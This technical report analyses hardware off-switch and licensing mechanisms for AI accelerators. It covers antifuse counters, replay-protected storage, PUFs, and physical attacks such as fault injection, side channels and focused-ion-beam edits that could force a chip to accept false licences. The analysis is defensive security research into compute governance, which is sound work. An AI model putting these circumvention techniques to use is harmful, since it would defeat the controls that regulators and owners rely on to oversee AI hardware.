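Daily licences for five years take 5 × 365 = 1,825 cells, and Petrie allows 2,000. The spare 175 cover about 35 unplanned restarts a year, each of which needs another licence because the usage allowance is still lost at every power cut. A chip that restarted more often would run out of cells before the five years are up and lock permanently.

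Petrie warns that the high voltage needed to write the antifuses comes from outside them, probably from a charge pump that several blocks share, and that an attacker might disable that supply. If a block granted the allowance anyway, the count would not change and one licence could be reused indefinitely. The block should therefore burn the cell, read it back and only then add the allowance. If the power were cut after the burn but before the allowance was added, the owner would lose one licence.

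For a whole chip the storage adds up. With 10,000 blocks, each with its own 2,000 cells, the chip needs 20 million. The largest array that eMemory offers on N3P holds 4,096 × 40 = 163,840 bits, so the number of arrays is:

20,000,000 ÷ 163,840 ≈ 122

Spreading the cells among the blocks would be even less practical with standard products. The smallest array on Synopsys's datasheet holds about 16,000 bits, eight times what a block needs, and includes its own charge pump. An array small enough for each block would have to be custom-designed.

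A permanent count therefore belongs in one central store. A single row of 2,000 cells would take up about 1% of one N3P array, and the thousands of blocks could go on using random nonces, which need no memory. However, an attacker who wants to falsify the count would have to attack only that store. Anything on the chip that relies on the count also needs a way to check that the number came from the central store.

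Special codes can reduce the number of write-once cells needed to store a value that changes. In 1982 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir showed how three cells can store a two-bit value and later a different one, which would otherwise take four. Writing the first value burns at most one cell. Writing the second brings the total to two or three, so the number of burned cells shows which of two tables to use for decoding. These codes would suit a value that can jump, such as an expiry date. They can't reduce the cells needed for a plain counter, because each step has to burn at least one cell, so 1,825 steps need 1,825 cells under any code.

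A counter uses fewer cells if it counts less often. Weekly licences would need only 260 cells over five years. A computation meter could keep its fast-changing total in ordinary registers and burn one cell for each day's worth of work. It should burn the cell before that work starts, because otherwise an owner could cut the power just before each burn and no work would ever be permanently recorded.

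### Keeping the count outside the die

The obvious substitute is a separate flash chip next to the AI chip. The AI chip can encrypt and sign the data it stores there, but a valid signature doesn't prove that the data is recent. An owner could copy the flash, use up the allowance, and then write the old copy back to restore the allowance.

Replay protection prevents this. Much of the flash storage in phones includes a replay-protected memory block, a small area that uses a secret key shared by the flash chip and the processor. With each write, the processor sends a code computed from the key, the data and the flash chip's current write count. The flash chip rejects any request with an old count, so replaying a recorded write fails. With each read, the processor sends a nonce, a number it has not used before, and the flash chip must include it in an authenticated reply, so replaying an old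 reply also fails.

The arrangement moves part of the risk to the flash chip, which holds a copy of the key and may be easier for an attacker to open than a leading-edge accelerator. An owner can also cut the wires or fit a blank replacement. The accelerator must therefore refuse to run without a valid reply and must never pair itself with a second flash chip. To do this, it needs at least a few hundred bits of its own permanent, write-once memory to store the shared key.

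Another option is to use a battery to keep a small block of SRAM powered when the rest of the chip is off. The SRAM accepts unlimited writes, but the battery has to sit outside the die, and anyone who cuts its wire erases the contents. This locks the chip if the SRAM holds the remaining allowance or a key the chip needs to run, but if it holds a record of past use, the owner can cut the wire to erase that record. Batteries also run down in warehouses, so some honest owners would find their chips locked.

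The chip could instead store no count and use a fresh nonce at each start, as in Petrie's main design. At each renewal, the chip could report its total for the authoriser to store in a database. After a power cut, the authoriser would assume that the chip had used the whole of its last licence. An owner would gain nothing from cutting the power, and shorter licences would make the assumption more accurate. This design exposes the chip to network failures and to flaws in its random number generator. It also requires owners to accept that an outside party holds the only full record of their use.

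### Off-switch blocks that store a secret

Two other variants of Petrie's off-switch store secrets on the chip in case public-key cryptography fails, for example because a quantum computer can forge signatures. The factory would write the secrets into antifuses while the chips are still in a trusted facility, before an attacker could interfere with the high-voltage supply.

In the first variant, each block has its own 256-bit key and checks licences with AES-256, a standard cipher in which both sides hold the same key. The keys for 10,000 blocks take up 2.56 million bits, or about 16 of the N3P arrays. Petrie cites an AES circuit of 20 square micrometres at 40 nanometres. That figure must be a mistake, because only a few dozen gates would fit in that area and AES needs thousands. The conclusion that the circuits are small enough to be practical still holds, since the signature checker they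 would replace also has thousands of gates.

The second variant uses no cryptography. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits, and the authoriser has a copy. The block's nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid licence contains their values. Anyone who records a licence therefore learns up to 50 secret bits. To slow the loss, Petrie would issue licences monthly and allows for about 100 over five years, including those for restarts. Together they would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret.

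For a new nonce, the attacker would then know, on average, 25 of the required bits and have to guess the other 25. The guessed bits have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible combinations. Petrie adds a one-second delay to each check, so trying them all would take about a year.

This is too optimistic if the attacker can also request new nonces, because some select mostly known bits. With half the secret exposed, about one nonce in 6,500 selects 12 or fewer unknown bits, which have at most 4,096 combinations. At one second per nonce and one second per guess, waiting for such a nonce and guessing its bits would take about two and a half hours per block. In practice, the licences would reveal some of the same bits, so the total exposed would be closer to 3,900 than 5,000, but the search would still take less than a day. The attacker could search on every block of the chip at once, and each success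 would unlock a block for a month.

The design can be repaired. If the block drew a new nonce after every wrong guess, the attacker could no longer work through the combinations for an easy one. Each of the 50 bits would be either known, with probability one half, or guessed correctly half the time, so the chance of success per attempt would be:

(3/4)⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.8 million

At two seconds per attempt, that takes about 41 days on average, which is longer than the month of use that a forged licence would give. Doubling the secret to 20,000 bits, while revealing the same number of bits, would raise the average to about a thousand years.

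But storage again limits how widely a chip could use this. Each block needs 10,000 bits, so one N3P array holds enough for 16 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would fill about 610 arrays. Petrie suggests mixing several types of block on a chip so that no single weakness unlocks all of it. This type could only be a small part of that mix.

Both variants depend on nobody reading the antifuses. Synopsys wrote in 2023 that visual inspection could hardly distinguish a burned cell from a blank one. But the company's *Strengthening Silicon-Level Security with the Synopsys Secure Storage Solution for OTP IP* (Balachandran, January 2026) warns that someone with physical access can extract the contents even from a chip without power. Synopsys now sells an add-on that encrypts the contents with AES-256, under a key that the chip derives from its SRAM at each start and never stores. An attacker who reads the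 cells of a switched-off chip gets only the encrypted contents, but the key and the decrypted secrets exist inside the chip while it is running.

Encryption is unsuitable for a write-once counter. Changing one bit of the count changes about half the bits of its encrypted form, and some of those would have to change from burned to blank, which is impossible. Each new value would therefore need 128 fresh cells (one AES block), whereas an unencrypted row needs one. A better design would encrypt the keys and leave the count readable, which Balachandran's description of configurable secure regions appears to allow. The count is not secret anyway, since the authoriser issued the licences and the owner used them.

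## Physical attacks that defeat features made only of logic

Nobody can forge a licence without the authoriser's private key, but the chip represents the result of its signature check as a voltage on a wire, and the remaining allowance as a set of voltages in a register. An owner who can open the package can try to change those voltages directly, without breaking the cryptography. El-Hadedy's proof that the WADJET gate never releases an unapproved job holds for any input, but only while the circuit behaves as the hardware code describes.

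Chip companies did not design today's data-centre security to withstand an owner who attacks the chip. Ansari points out that confidential computing, which hides a cloud customer's data from the company running the machine, generally leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Smart cards offer more relevant experience, because the holder of a bank card has always been a possible attacker. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, outlines the attacks that certification laboratories must consider and explains how to score them.

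### Disturbing the circuit for an instant

Fault injection uses a brief change in the supply voltage or the clock, or a pulse of light or electromagnetic energy, to make a circuit produce one wrong result and then carry on normally. ENISA lists effects such as a skipped instruction, a reversed test result and a wrong value read from memory. Any of these might make a licence check accept an invalid licence. A disturbed random number generator might produce only ones, so the nonce would repeat and an old licence would work again. Permanent counters are also at risk, because a weakly written increment can later read as a lower count. ENISA mentions a checksum as a defence.

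Some of the equipment for these attacks is cheap. ENISA classes a workstation for causing electrical disturbances as standard equipment, which costs up to €10,000, and a high-end laser workstation as specialised, at €10,000 to €200,000. *SoK* (2025), a survey of fault injection, gives a wider range of costs for attacks that use light or radiation. The first laser experiment used a $30 flashgun and an $8 laser pointer and caused random faults, while a later experiment used a million-dollar X-ray beam to affect a single transistor.

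The hard part of a laser attack is precision. According to the survey, experiments in 2016 showed that a laser could change individual bits in a 45-nanometre chip, with some limitations. AI accelerators are made with processes many generations finer, so a laser spot would cover several transistors at once. Changes to the voltage or clock need no aim because they tend to affect the whole chip, so smaller transistors are less of an obstacle.

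The usual defences are repeated checks, random delays and circuits that detect abnormal conditions. Petrie proposes building such detectors into the off-switch blocks, where they would reset the allowance.

### Observing signals

A chip's power use and electromagnetic radiation vary slightly with the data it processes. With enough measurements, an expert can sometimes work out a secret key from these variations, which engineers call side channels. Attackers can also use infrared light, which passes through silicon, to see which parts of a circuit are active.

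Observation poses little danger to the main off-switch design, because its blocks hold no secret. It could only help an attacker find where to disturb or edit the chip. Observation is much more dangerous to off-switch variants that store secret keys and to any meter that signs its reports. Someone with a copy of a meter's signing key could report any usage they liked.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block once designers add glitch detectors, random masking and cryptography that always takes the same time. But masking and constant timing hide secrets, so a block that only checks signatures against a public key doesn't need them. The doubt is more justified for glitch detectors and for blocks that hold secret keys.

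ENISA rates high-end oscilloscopes and electromagnetic measuring stations as specialised equipment. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) describes using heat and laser imaging to find circuits on a 12th-generation Intel processor, a 10-nanometre-class chip. Laboratories that look for manufacturing defects can examine much finer circuits. *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* reports measurements at chosen points in 2-nanometre circuits. The engineers were looking for defects in small circuits such as a ring oscillator, which is much simpler than following a secret through a working accelerator.

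Wires between dies are more exposed. The 2024 paper *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* tested a programmable AMD chip with several dies on an interposer and found that the circuits driving the interposer's wires were comparatively easy to probe. AI accelerators are built the same way, so a designer should keep secrets on one die or encrypt them before they leave it. Other defences include giving every chip different secrets, so that a successful measurement unlocks only one chip.

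### Editing wires

A focused ion beam (FIB) is a narrow stream of charged atoms, usually gallium, that can cut a chip's wires or deposit new ones. Chip companies use it to repair prototypes without paying for new masks. When Intel demonstrated its 486 processor in 1989, every chip on stage worked only because of such a repair, according to *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit*.

An attacker could use the same tool to disconnect a sensor, or to permanently set a wire to the state that means "valid licence". ENISA puts a high-end machine in its most expensive class, above €200,000, and says that operating one takes an expert even when the job is simple and well described. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) found no public case of an ion-beam attack on a phone's main processor. However, chip companies have published accounts of editing their own 7-nanometre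 chips.

Petrie's defences include giving each block several copies of its allowance counter and placing the security transistors right beside the logic they control. If an attacker's beam slips, it then ruins the chip. Smart card designers also cover sensitive circuits with a mesh of monitored wires.

### Reading permanent memory

Synopsys warns that an attacker can read a chip's permanent memory while the power is off. The chip's alarms don't work then, and the attacker can take as long as needed. ENISA says it is possible to read and to set stored bits, depending on the memory technology. It doesn't specify a process node for either attack, so a cautious designer would assume that a good laboratory can read any memory on a current chip. ENISA puts high-end electron microscopes and reverse-engineering workstations in its most expensive class of equipment.

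Attackers would target private keys and the secrets that some off-switch variants share with the authoriser, since the off-switch's public key and a write-once count are not secret. Designers can encrypt the private keys and shared secrets, make them different on every chip or, best of all, avoid storing them. To lower a write-once count, an attacker would have to repair burned cells or cause the circuit that reads them to return a wrong value.

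### How evaluators score an attack

Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying security products, scores attacks in points so that laboratories can compare a cheap attack that takes months with an expensive one that takes a day. Under ENISA's version for smart cards, evaluators score each attack in two phases. Identification is the work of developing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another device, which ENISA assumes is done by a different attacker using the first attacker's written instructions.

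Evaluators assign points to both phases, identification and exploitation, for time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of samples and equipment. For example, work that takes more than a month adds 5 points in identification and 8 in exploitation. Using design information that only a few teams at the manufacturer can see adds 6 and 5, respectively. Evaluators also add points if they used special samples with known secrets or disabled protections, which a real attacker would have trouble obtaining.

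The scores for the two phases are then added to rate how strong an attacker the chip can resist. A total of 16 to 20 means resistance to attackers with "basic" potential, 21 to 24 "enhanced-basic", 25 to 30 "moderate", and 31 or more "high". A total below 16 gets no rating.

In a hypothetical attack that extracts a secret from a chip, an expert needs more than a month, 10 to 29 samples and closely held design information to develop the attack, and just under a month to repeat it on another chip.

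| Factor | Identification | Exploitation if each chip has its own secret | Exploitation if all chips share one secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Design knowledge | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialised equipment | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Phase total | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| Both phases | | 32, "high" | 18, "basic" |

The laboratory work is the same in both cases, but the rating falls from the top of the scale almost to the bottom because ENISA gives no exploitation points when the first attack has revealed a master key that all the devices share.

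These points are less useful for assessing attacks on a large fleet. The exploitation score covers repeating the attack on one more device, so an attack that takes three weeks per chip gets the same score whether the attacker wants ten chips or 10,000. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, which depends on the cost of attacking each chip.

### Are the newest chips too fine to edit?

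Petrie argues, among other things, that AI accelerators use nodes, such as those below 7 nanometres, whose features are too small for most common ion-beam tools to resolve. Some evidence supports this. A 2023 industry roadmap in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* says that existing electron and ion beams can no longer resolve the small features of advanced nodes. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) puts the smallest possible hole at 100 nanometres across, which is already too wide to reach the target directly in most 20- and 28-nanometre designs.

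EAG, a commercial laboratory, has edited 7-nanometre chips for its customers, using special techniques to reach the target. It says that edits are possible on any node if the engineers can find a place with enough room around it. *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* also describes a 7-nanometre case, done with an ordinary gallium beam. An edit needs only one suitable wire, and the upper wiring layers are much coarser than the transistors.

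Neither example is below 7 nanometres, so they don't strictly refute Petrie. But laboratories do this work confidentially for chip designers, so the lack of published edits at 5 or 3 nanometres is only weak evidence that nobody can make them. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* advertises a machine for precise edits on "today's leading-edge devices". Small features make edits slower and more likely to fail, but designers should not count on small features to make edits impossible.

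A lack of design information may be a bigger obstacle. EAG's engineers use the customer's layout files to steer the beam. A smuggler would have to steal those files or reconstruct the layout from the chip. A government might get the files from a company that helped design or manufacture the chip.

### Ten thousand blocks on ten thousand chips

Petrie's other argument, that an attacker would have to make thousands of edits to every chip, is much stronger. According to EAG Laboratories, an edit costs hundreds or thousands of dollars and takes hours. Even if an attacker could bypass one block for $100 in one hour, bypassing every block on a chip with 10,000 blocks would cost $1 million and occupy a machine for about 14 months. To finish 10,000 chips in a year, the attacker would need more than 11,000 machines running day and night.

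Failures make matters worse. Akerson (2023), in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, warns that nobody has a 100% success rate, not even experts. If 99.9% of edits succeeded and each failure ruined the chip, the share of chips that survived all the edits would be:

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000

Half of the chips would survive only if no more than about one edit in 14,000 failed. Petrie says in one place that an attacker must disable only "the majority" of the blocks, but halving the number of edits would not make the attack practical.

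An attack's total cost is its one-off cost plus the cost per chip times the number of chips. The table assumes $50 million to develop each attack and $1,000 to edit a chip that has only one central check. Both figures are invented for illustration.

| Attack | One-off cost | Cost per chip | Total for 10,000 chips | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit all 10,000 blocks | $50 million | $1 million | $10.05 billion | $1,005,000 |
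| Edit one central check | $50 million | $1,000 | $60 million | $6,000 |
| Use a shared secret or reusable flaw | $50 million | Close to zero | $50 million | $5,000 |

The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with about $1 billion. It could not afford the first attack, which would cost far more than buying the same number of accelerators at tens of thousands of dollars each. It could easily afford the other two. The $50 million development cost would protect a fleet of ten chips, because it comes to $5 million per chip, but it adds only $5,000 per chip for a fleet of 10,000.

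This result depends on edits staying slow. If a future machine could bypass a block in ten seconds, each chip would take 28 hours, and 32 machines could process the fleet in a year. The machines would still need an extremely low failure rate.

Having many blocks is less helpful against disturbances. Petrie notes that a disturbance aimed at a single check is usually unreliable, and that an attacker would have to succeed against thousands of separate circuits. But these successes don't have to come at the same moment. A failed attempt may do no lasting damage, and a block that has accepted a false licence keeps working until its allowance runs out. Suppose that each attempt reaches the whole chip and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling any given block. A single block would take 1,000 attempts on average. The average number needed to fool all 10,000 at least once is:

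1,000 × (ln 10,000 + 0.58) ≈ 9,800

Defeating 10,000 blocks would take only about ten times as many attempts as defeating one. Random timing in each block would lower the chance of success per attempt, but the successes would still add up. Petrie's glitch detectors, if reliable, would help more than random timing or additional blocks. If they reset the allowance whenever they detected a disturbance, the attacker would lose any earlier successes and again have to defeat nearly all the blocks at once. Crashing the chip would have the same effect, because every block restarts with an allowance of zero.

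### Weaknesses that all the blocks share

The argument for redundancy holds only if defeating one block doesn't help an attacker defeat the next. Cutting the wires in one block doesn't help with the others, but a mistake in the hardware code does, because every block on every chip is a copy of the same design. If a faulty signature check accepted a certain kind of malformed licence, an attacker could send that licence to all the blocks through the normal channel, without opening any packages. Someone who stole the authoriser's private key could do the same with validly signed licences.

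Petrie and Aarne want their flexHEG hardware to be secure against non-invasive attacks, which scale easily, but only resistant to invasive ones. Besides the mix of block types, Petrie suggests several physical layouts of the main off-switch design. An attacker would then need a separate flaw for each type. This protects well against a bug in one signature method, but it multiplies design and testing work and doesn't help if all the types depend on a shared part, such as a test mode that switches them all off.

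Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the most serious threat from a government. Editing thousands of chips one by one is implausible even for a state, but a backdoor inserted at the design firm, foundry or packaging plant would be in every chip of a production run. Petrie proposes the same kind of audit as for the guarantee processor, which scans randomly chosen chips. The sample can be small if the backdoor is in the masks, because every chip would have it. A change made to only a few chips would be harder to find.

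### What backside power delivery changes

In most chips, the wires for power and signals share the layers above the transistors. Engineers usually study a finished chip from the other side, and attackers can do the same. The packaging plant mounts the die face down, so its silicon back is on top, and infrared light can pass through the silicon to the transistors.

Backside power delivery closes the attack route through the back of the die by moving the power wiring there. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* reports that Intel's 18A process, which has this feature, is already in production. TSMC will introduce it at A16, the node after N2, so accelerators made on N4P, N3P or N2 don't have it.

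Backside power makes chips much harder to examine with laboratory tools. *Die-Level Defect Localization of Super Power Rail Using Dynamic Lock-In Thermography* (2025) reports that laser and light-emission methods no longer work on A16 because too little light gets through the metal. It uses heat to find defects instead. Thermo Fisher Scientific says that grinding away the back of the chip would destroy the power connections. The 2023 roadmap forecast that backside power would be the greatest challenge yet for circuit editing.

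But chip companies have to find defects to improve yield, so they are developing new ways to examine the circuits inside. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete set of methods that Intel built for these chips. Ke, Tsai and Lin (2025) used an electron beam on an A16 device in *Failure Analysis of a 2nm device with BSPDN Architecture*. Researchers at Nvidia and the X-ray company Sigray have worked on using X-rays, which can penetrate the metal, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *X-Ray Device Alteration (XDA) of Flip-Chip Packaged FinFET Devices*.

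These methods make an attacker more dependent on confidential design data. An electron beam needs a direct line of sight to the wire, and a high-performance chip has more than ten layers of metal on the front. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) describes how engineers can choose where to open a hole using simulations and the chip's test design, neither of which an outsider would have. Backside power should therefore make circuits harder to observe and edit for some years, especially for attackers without help from inside the industry. It protects much less against disturbances to the supply voltage or measurements of power use, because the chip still draws its power from outside.

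Designers who can no longer look into a chip also have more reason to build in electrical access for testing, which is a drawback for the defender. At a November 2025 meeting, failure analysts debated "controlled override paths" that would let them bypass a chip's security to diagnose faults, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (2026). An override that worked on every chip would be the kind of reusable weakness that makes thousands of blocks useless. A governance chip would need such paths permanently disabled before it left the factory, or protected by a key unique to that chip.

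## Deriving keys from manufacturing variation: physical unclonable functions

Giving every chip its own key limits what an attacker gains from breaking one chip, but a good laboratory may be able to read the antifuses that usually hold such a key. A chip with a physical unclonable function (PUF) doesn't need to store the key. Each time it starts up, it derives the same key from small differences between its transistors.

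### How an SRAM PUF rebuilds its key

An SRAM cell stores its bit in two inverters, gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, each feeding the other. The two have identical designs, but the finished transistors switch on at slightly different voltages. When the cell powers on, this mismatch usually determines whether it settles at 0 or 1. Most cells settle at the same value every time. As Synopsys' *SRAM PUF* explains, a small number are so evenly balanced that noise determines the value, so the memory's contents differ slightly each time it powers on.

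One wrong bit in a key makes a signature or a decryption fail. The chip therefore takes a reference reading once, a step called enrolment, and calculates helper data that let it correct later readings. In the example below, five cells protect one key bit. At enrolment, the chip picks a key bit at random, in this case 1, repeats it five times and records as helper data where the copies differ from the reading.

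| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at enrolment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Key bit, repeated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Helper data: 1 where the two rows differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Later reading, with an error in cell 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Later reading, flipped where the helper data have a 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The majority in the last row is 1, so the chip recovers the key bit despite the error. Someone who sees only the helper data can tell that the cells read either 10110 or 01001. The key bit is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so they learn nothing about the key if both patterns are equally likely.

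This scheme needs one bit of helper data per cell, and the data must persist without power. A PUF therefore takes up more permanent memory than the key it replaces. But unlike a stored key, the helper data doesn't have to be secret, so an ordinary flash chip on the circuit board can store it.

### How many errors a code can absorb

The bit error rate is the share of bits in a reading that differ from the enrolled values. Suppose it is 5%, and the chip uses 15 cells for each bit of a 256-bit key, or 3,840 cells in all. A key bit comes out wrong if at least eight of its 15 cells are wrong, which has a probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The chance that the whole key fails is:

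256 × 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 start in 21,000

A chip that restarted every day would fail about once in 60 years, but in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, about five would fail at each full restart. Reading the memory again would fix some of these failures, but most would occur in chips that happen to have several badly balanced cells in one group, and those chips would tend to fail again. The scheme also has little margin, since at an error rate of 13% the key would fail about once in 18 starts.

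Stronger codes are much more reliable with fewer cells. *Reliability Analysis of FinFET-Based SRAM PUFs* (Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues, 2022) proposed a two-stage code. The first stage turns each group of 32 cells into a six-bit symbol and estimates its reliability. The second takes 31 symbols, discards the five least reliable and can correct two more errors among the rest. In simulation, these 992 cells produced a 128-bit key that failed about once in a billion attempts, even with 12% of the bits wrong. Two such sets would give a 256-bit key from 1,984 cells, about half as many as the 15-fold repetition needs.

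### Uniqueness and entropy

A reliable key is no use if every chip produces the same one. Uniqueness is the average share of bits that differ between two chips, and the ideal is 50%. *Performance evaluation of SRAM-PUF* found values close to 50% at the 14, 10 and 7 nanometre process nodes.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the bits are to someone who knows the design. A cell that is equally likely to start at 0 or 1 contributes one bit of entropy, and a biased cell contributes less. Helper data make bias more harmful because they leave only two possible patterns for each group of cells. If the cells favour 1, an attacker can guess the pattern with more ones.

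With groups of 15 cells that each start at 1 with a probability of 60%, this guess is right for each key bit 79% of the time. The chance of guessing all 256 bits at the first attempt rises from 1 in 2²⁵⁶ to about 1 in 2⁸⁸, which is still negligible. If each cell started at 1 with a probability of 80%, the attacker would guess the whole key about a third of the time.

Designers therefore have to measure the bias at each node and remove it before calculating the helper data. Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, in *Modeling and Analysis of SRAM PUF Bias Patterns in 14nm and 7nm*, studied start-up patterns that vary with temperature and warn that predictable patterns make attacks more likely. Because these patterns vary with temperature, designers need to check the bias at more than one temperature.

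### Other kinds of PUF and what they need from the factory

An oxide-breakdown PUF applies a high voltage to two identical transistors until the insulation in one fails. Which one fails is random, and the damage is permanent, so later readings hardly vary. PUFsecurity (2021), which sells this type of PUF, cites a 40-nanometre design with no bit errors before correction. According to Design & Reuse, eMemory offers a version of its N3P antifuse memory with a built-in PUF.

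The damage in an oxide-breakdown PUF is permanent, so an attacker can also look for it when the power is off, as in an antifuse memory filled with random numbers. Researchers have used an electron microscope to see which transistor in each pair had broken, and identified more than 99.9% of the bits correctly. At that accuracy, an attacker would recover an entire 256-bit key at least three times in four.

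A ring-oscillator PUF compares the speeds of two identically designed loops of logic gates. It averages out the noise in the loops and keeps the fixed difference in speed, whereas Petrie's off-switch uses that noise to make a fresh random number each time. Cook, Tripp and colleagues describe an improved design for FPGAs with fewer than one error per million bits. They consider this low enough for many applications to omit error correction. At one error per million bits, a 256-bit key would fail about once in 3,900 starts, so a large fleet of accelerators would still need some correction.

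Ring oscillators use ordinary gates, but if layout software gives one loop longer wires than the other, that loop will be slower on every chip and the bit will be predictable. In *Synthesizable PUF Design with Library Characterization for Secure Storage in Edge Devices*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) instead drew a special PUF cell and added it to a 65-nanometre standard-cell library, so that design software could place it like any other cell. In simulation, the PUF added at most 5.72% to the area of an encryption circuit. Engineers would still have to redraw the cell's hand-made layout and characterise the cell for each new node.

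| PUF type | Source of the variation | Class of feature | What a new node requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Start-up state of memory cells | Logic-only, apart from storage for the helper data | Measurements of error rate and bias in the node's standard SRAM |
| Ring oscillator | Speed of matched loops of gates | Logic-only, with controlled placement and wiring | A matched layout and measurements of bias |
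| Special PUF cell | Mismatch between transistors in a purpose-made circuit | Custom block | New layout and test silicon |
| Oxide breakdown | Which of two transistors breaks first | Custom block | New layout, test silicon and a high-voltage supply |
| RRAM | Random differences between resistive memory cells | Process-step feature | The extra memory layer |

Neustadter, Schrijen and Simons (2026) of Synopsys, in *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF*, say that the company's SRAM PUF works at every foundry and node without tuning, because standard SRAM is available from a node's first release. They say PUFs with custom analogue circuits need tuning and requalification each time. Synopsys sells the SRAM type, so it has an interest in the comparison, but engineers at Nvidia also found difficulties with custom PUFs at fine nodes. In *High-Density and Low-Power PUF Designs in 5nm*,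 Kudva, Sinangil and colleagues (2024) report that strict layout rules get in the way of the usual circuits for finding unstable cells.

Another practical advantage of SRAM PUFs is that engineers can measure start-up behaviour on existing products without waiting for a test chip of their own, because any chip at a given node contains SRAM.

### Measurements from 16 to 3 nanometres

Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues did this in 2022 with three commercial chips, including an Nvidia processor for small embedded computers. Their SRAM results appear below with later results for custom cells.

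| Node | Chip | PUF type | Bit errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | Nvidia, made by TSMC | SRAM | Up to 14% |
| 14 nm | NXP, made by Samsung | SRAM | Up to 10% |
| 7 nm | Xilinx, made by TSMC | SRAM | Up to 11% |
| 5 nm | Nvidia's PUF designs | Custom cells | 23 and 39 times lower after masking unstable cells |
| 3 nm | University of Vermont and Marvell | Custom cells | 3.48 in 100,000 |
| 2 nm | No published measurement | | |

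Masoumian and colleagues give the 16-nanometre chip's maximum error rate as 14% in one place and less than 13% in another. Both figures are below the 28% that an earlier study measured at 40 nanometres. Finer transistors vary more, so more cells strongly favour one value at power-up. Temperature had little effect, probably because heat increases both the mismatch between transistors and the noise. In simulation, high-performance SRAM had error rates of 1 to 3%, compared with 6 to 12% for low-power SRAM. Accelerators would benefit from the lower rate, but nobody has confirmed it in the SRAM of a leading-edge accelerator.

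The 3-nanometre result comes from *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues, 2024). Hunt-Schroeder was a doctoral student at the University of Vermont and a manager at the chip company Marvell (Moore, 2024, *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes*). The error rate is very low, but without correction a 256-bit key would fail about once in 112 starts. Using three cells for each key bit and taking a majority vote would reduce that to about once in a million starts.

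Hunt-Schroeder's dissertation, *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction*, reports on test chips at GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre node and TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre nodes. It describes a way to find stable bits from readings under a single test condition, which reduced errors to zero in some silicon tests. The chip must then store a record of which cells to use. Deliberately ageing the cells in the factory removes that need but adds time and cost to testing every chip.

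The nearest evidence for 2 nanometres is a 2025 design by Karpinskyy and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues cite. Karpinskyy's team built it with two types of 3-nanometre transistor, including a gate-all-around type, whose gate surrounds the channel. TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, also uses gate-all-around transistors, but it differs from the process Karpinskyy's team used, so their result doesn't give designers an error rate for N2.

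### What heat and age do to the fingerprint

Ageing is a greater concern than temperature at start-up. A transistor's switching voltage drifts while the transistor stays on. A cell that keeps holding its start-up value wears out the same transistors that gave it that value, so it becomes less likely to start up with that value again.

*Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs* (Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates for four memories in two boards with 14-nanometre chips. The rates started at 4 to 6% and were still below 13% after 18 weeks at 75 °C. The paper counts those weeks as about half a year of ageing at room temperature. A busy accelerator may well run at 75 °C, and for such a chip the test represents about 18 weeks of work.

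They extrapolate the increase linearly to at least 36 percentage points over three years, which would leave the readings close to random. This is probably far too pessimistic, because drift grows with the fourth root of time in the ageing model they use. If errors grow in proportion to drift, five years at 75 °C would roughly double the 18-week increase of 6 to 7 points, bringing the total error rate to about 17 to 19%. That is still well above the 12% that the two-stage code was tested on.

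The usual remedy is to write the opposite of the start-up pattern into the cells after each reading. Ageing then wears the competing transistors and strengthens each cell's preference. In the researchers' simulation of about three years, this reduced the share of cells needing correction from 17.5% to 4.5%, and error rates also fell in the real chips. However, the inverse of the secret pattern stays in memory as long as the chip runs, so designers must make sure that no other part of the chip can read it.

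### Fitting a PUF into an accelerator

A block of 1,984 cells takes up only 248 bytes on a die with tens of megabytes of SRAM. The design effort goes into protecting those bytes from everything else that happens during start-up.

Start-up code normally clears memory, and self-test circuits fill it with test patterns. Designers have to keep both away from the PUF block until the chip has read it. A reset that leaves the power on also leaves the old contents in place, so the block needs its own power switch or the chip has to wait for a full power cut. Traces of the old contents can remain for a short time after a power cut, and longer in the cold. Large memories also have spare rows that replace faulty ones. If those replacements changed after enrolment, the chip would read different cells and get the wrong key.

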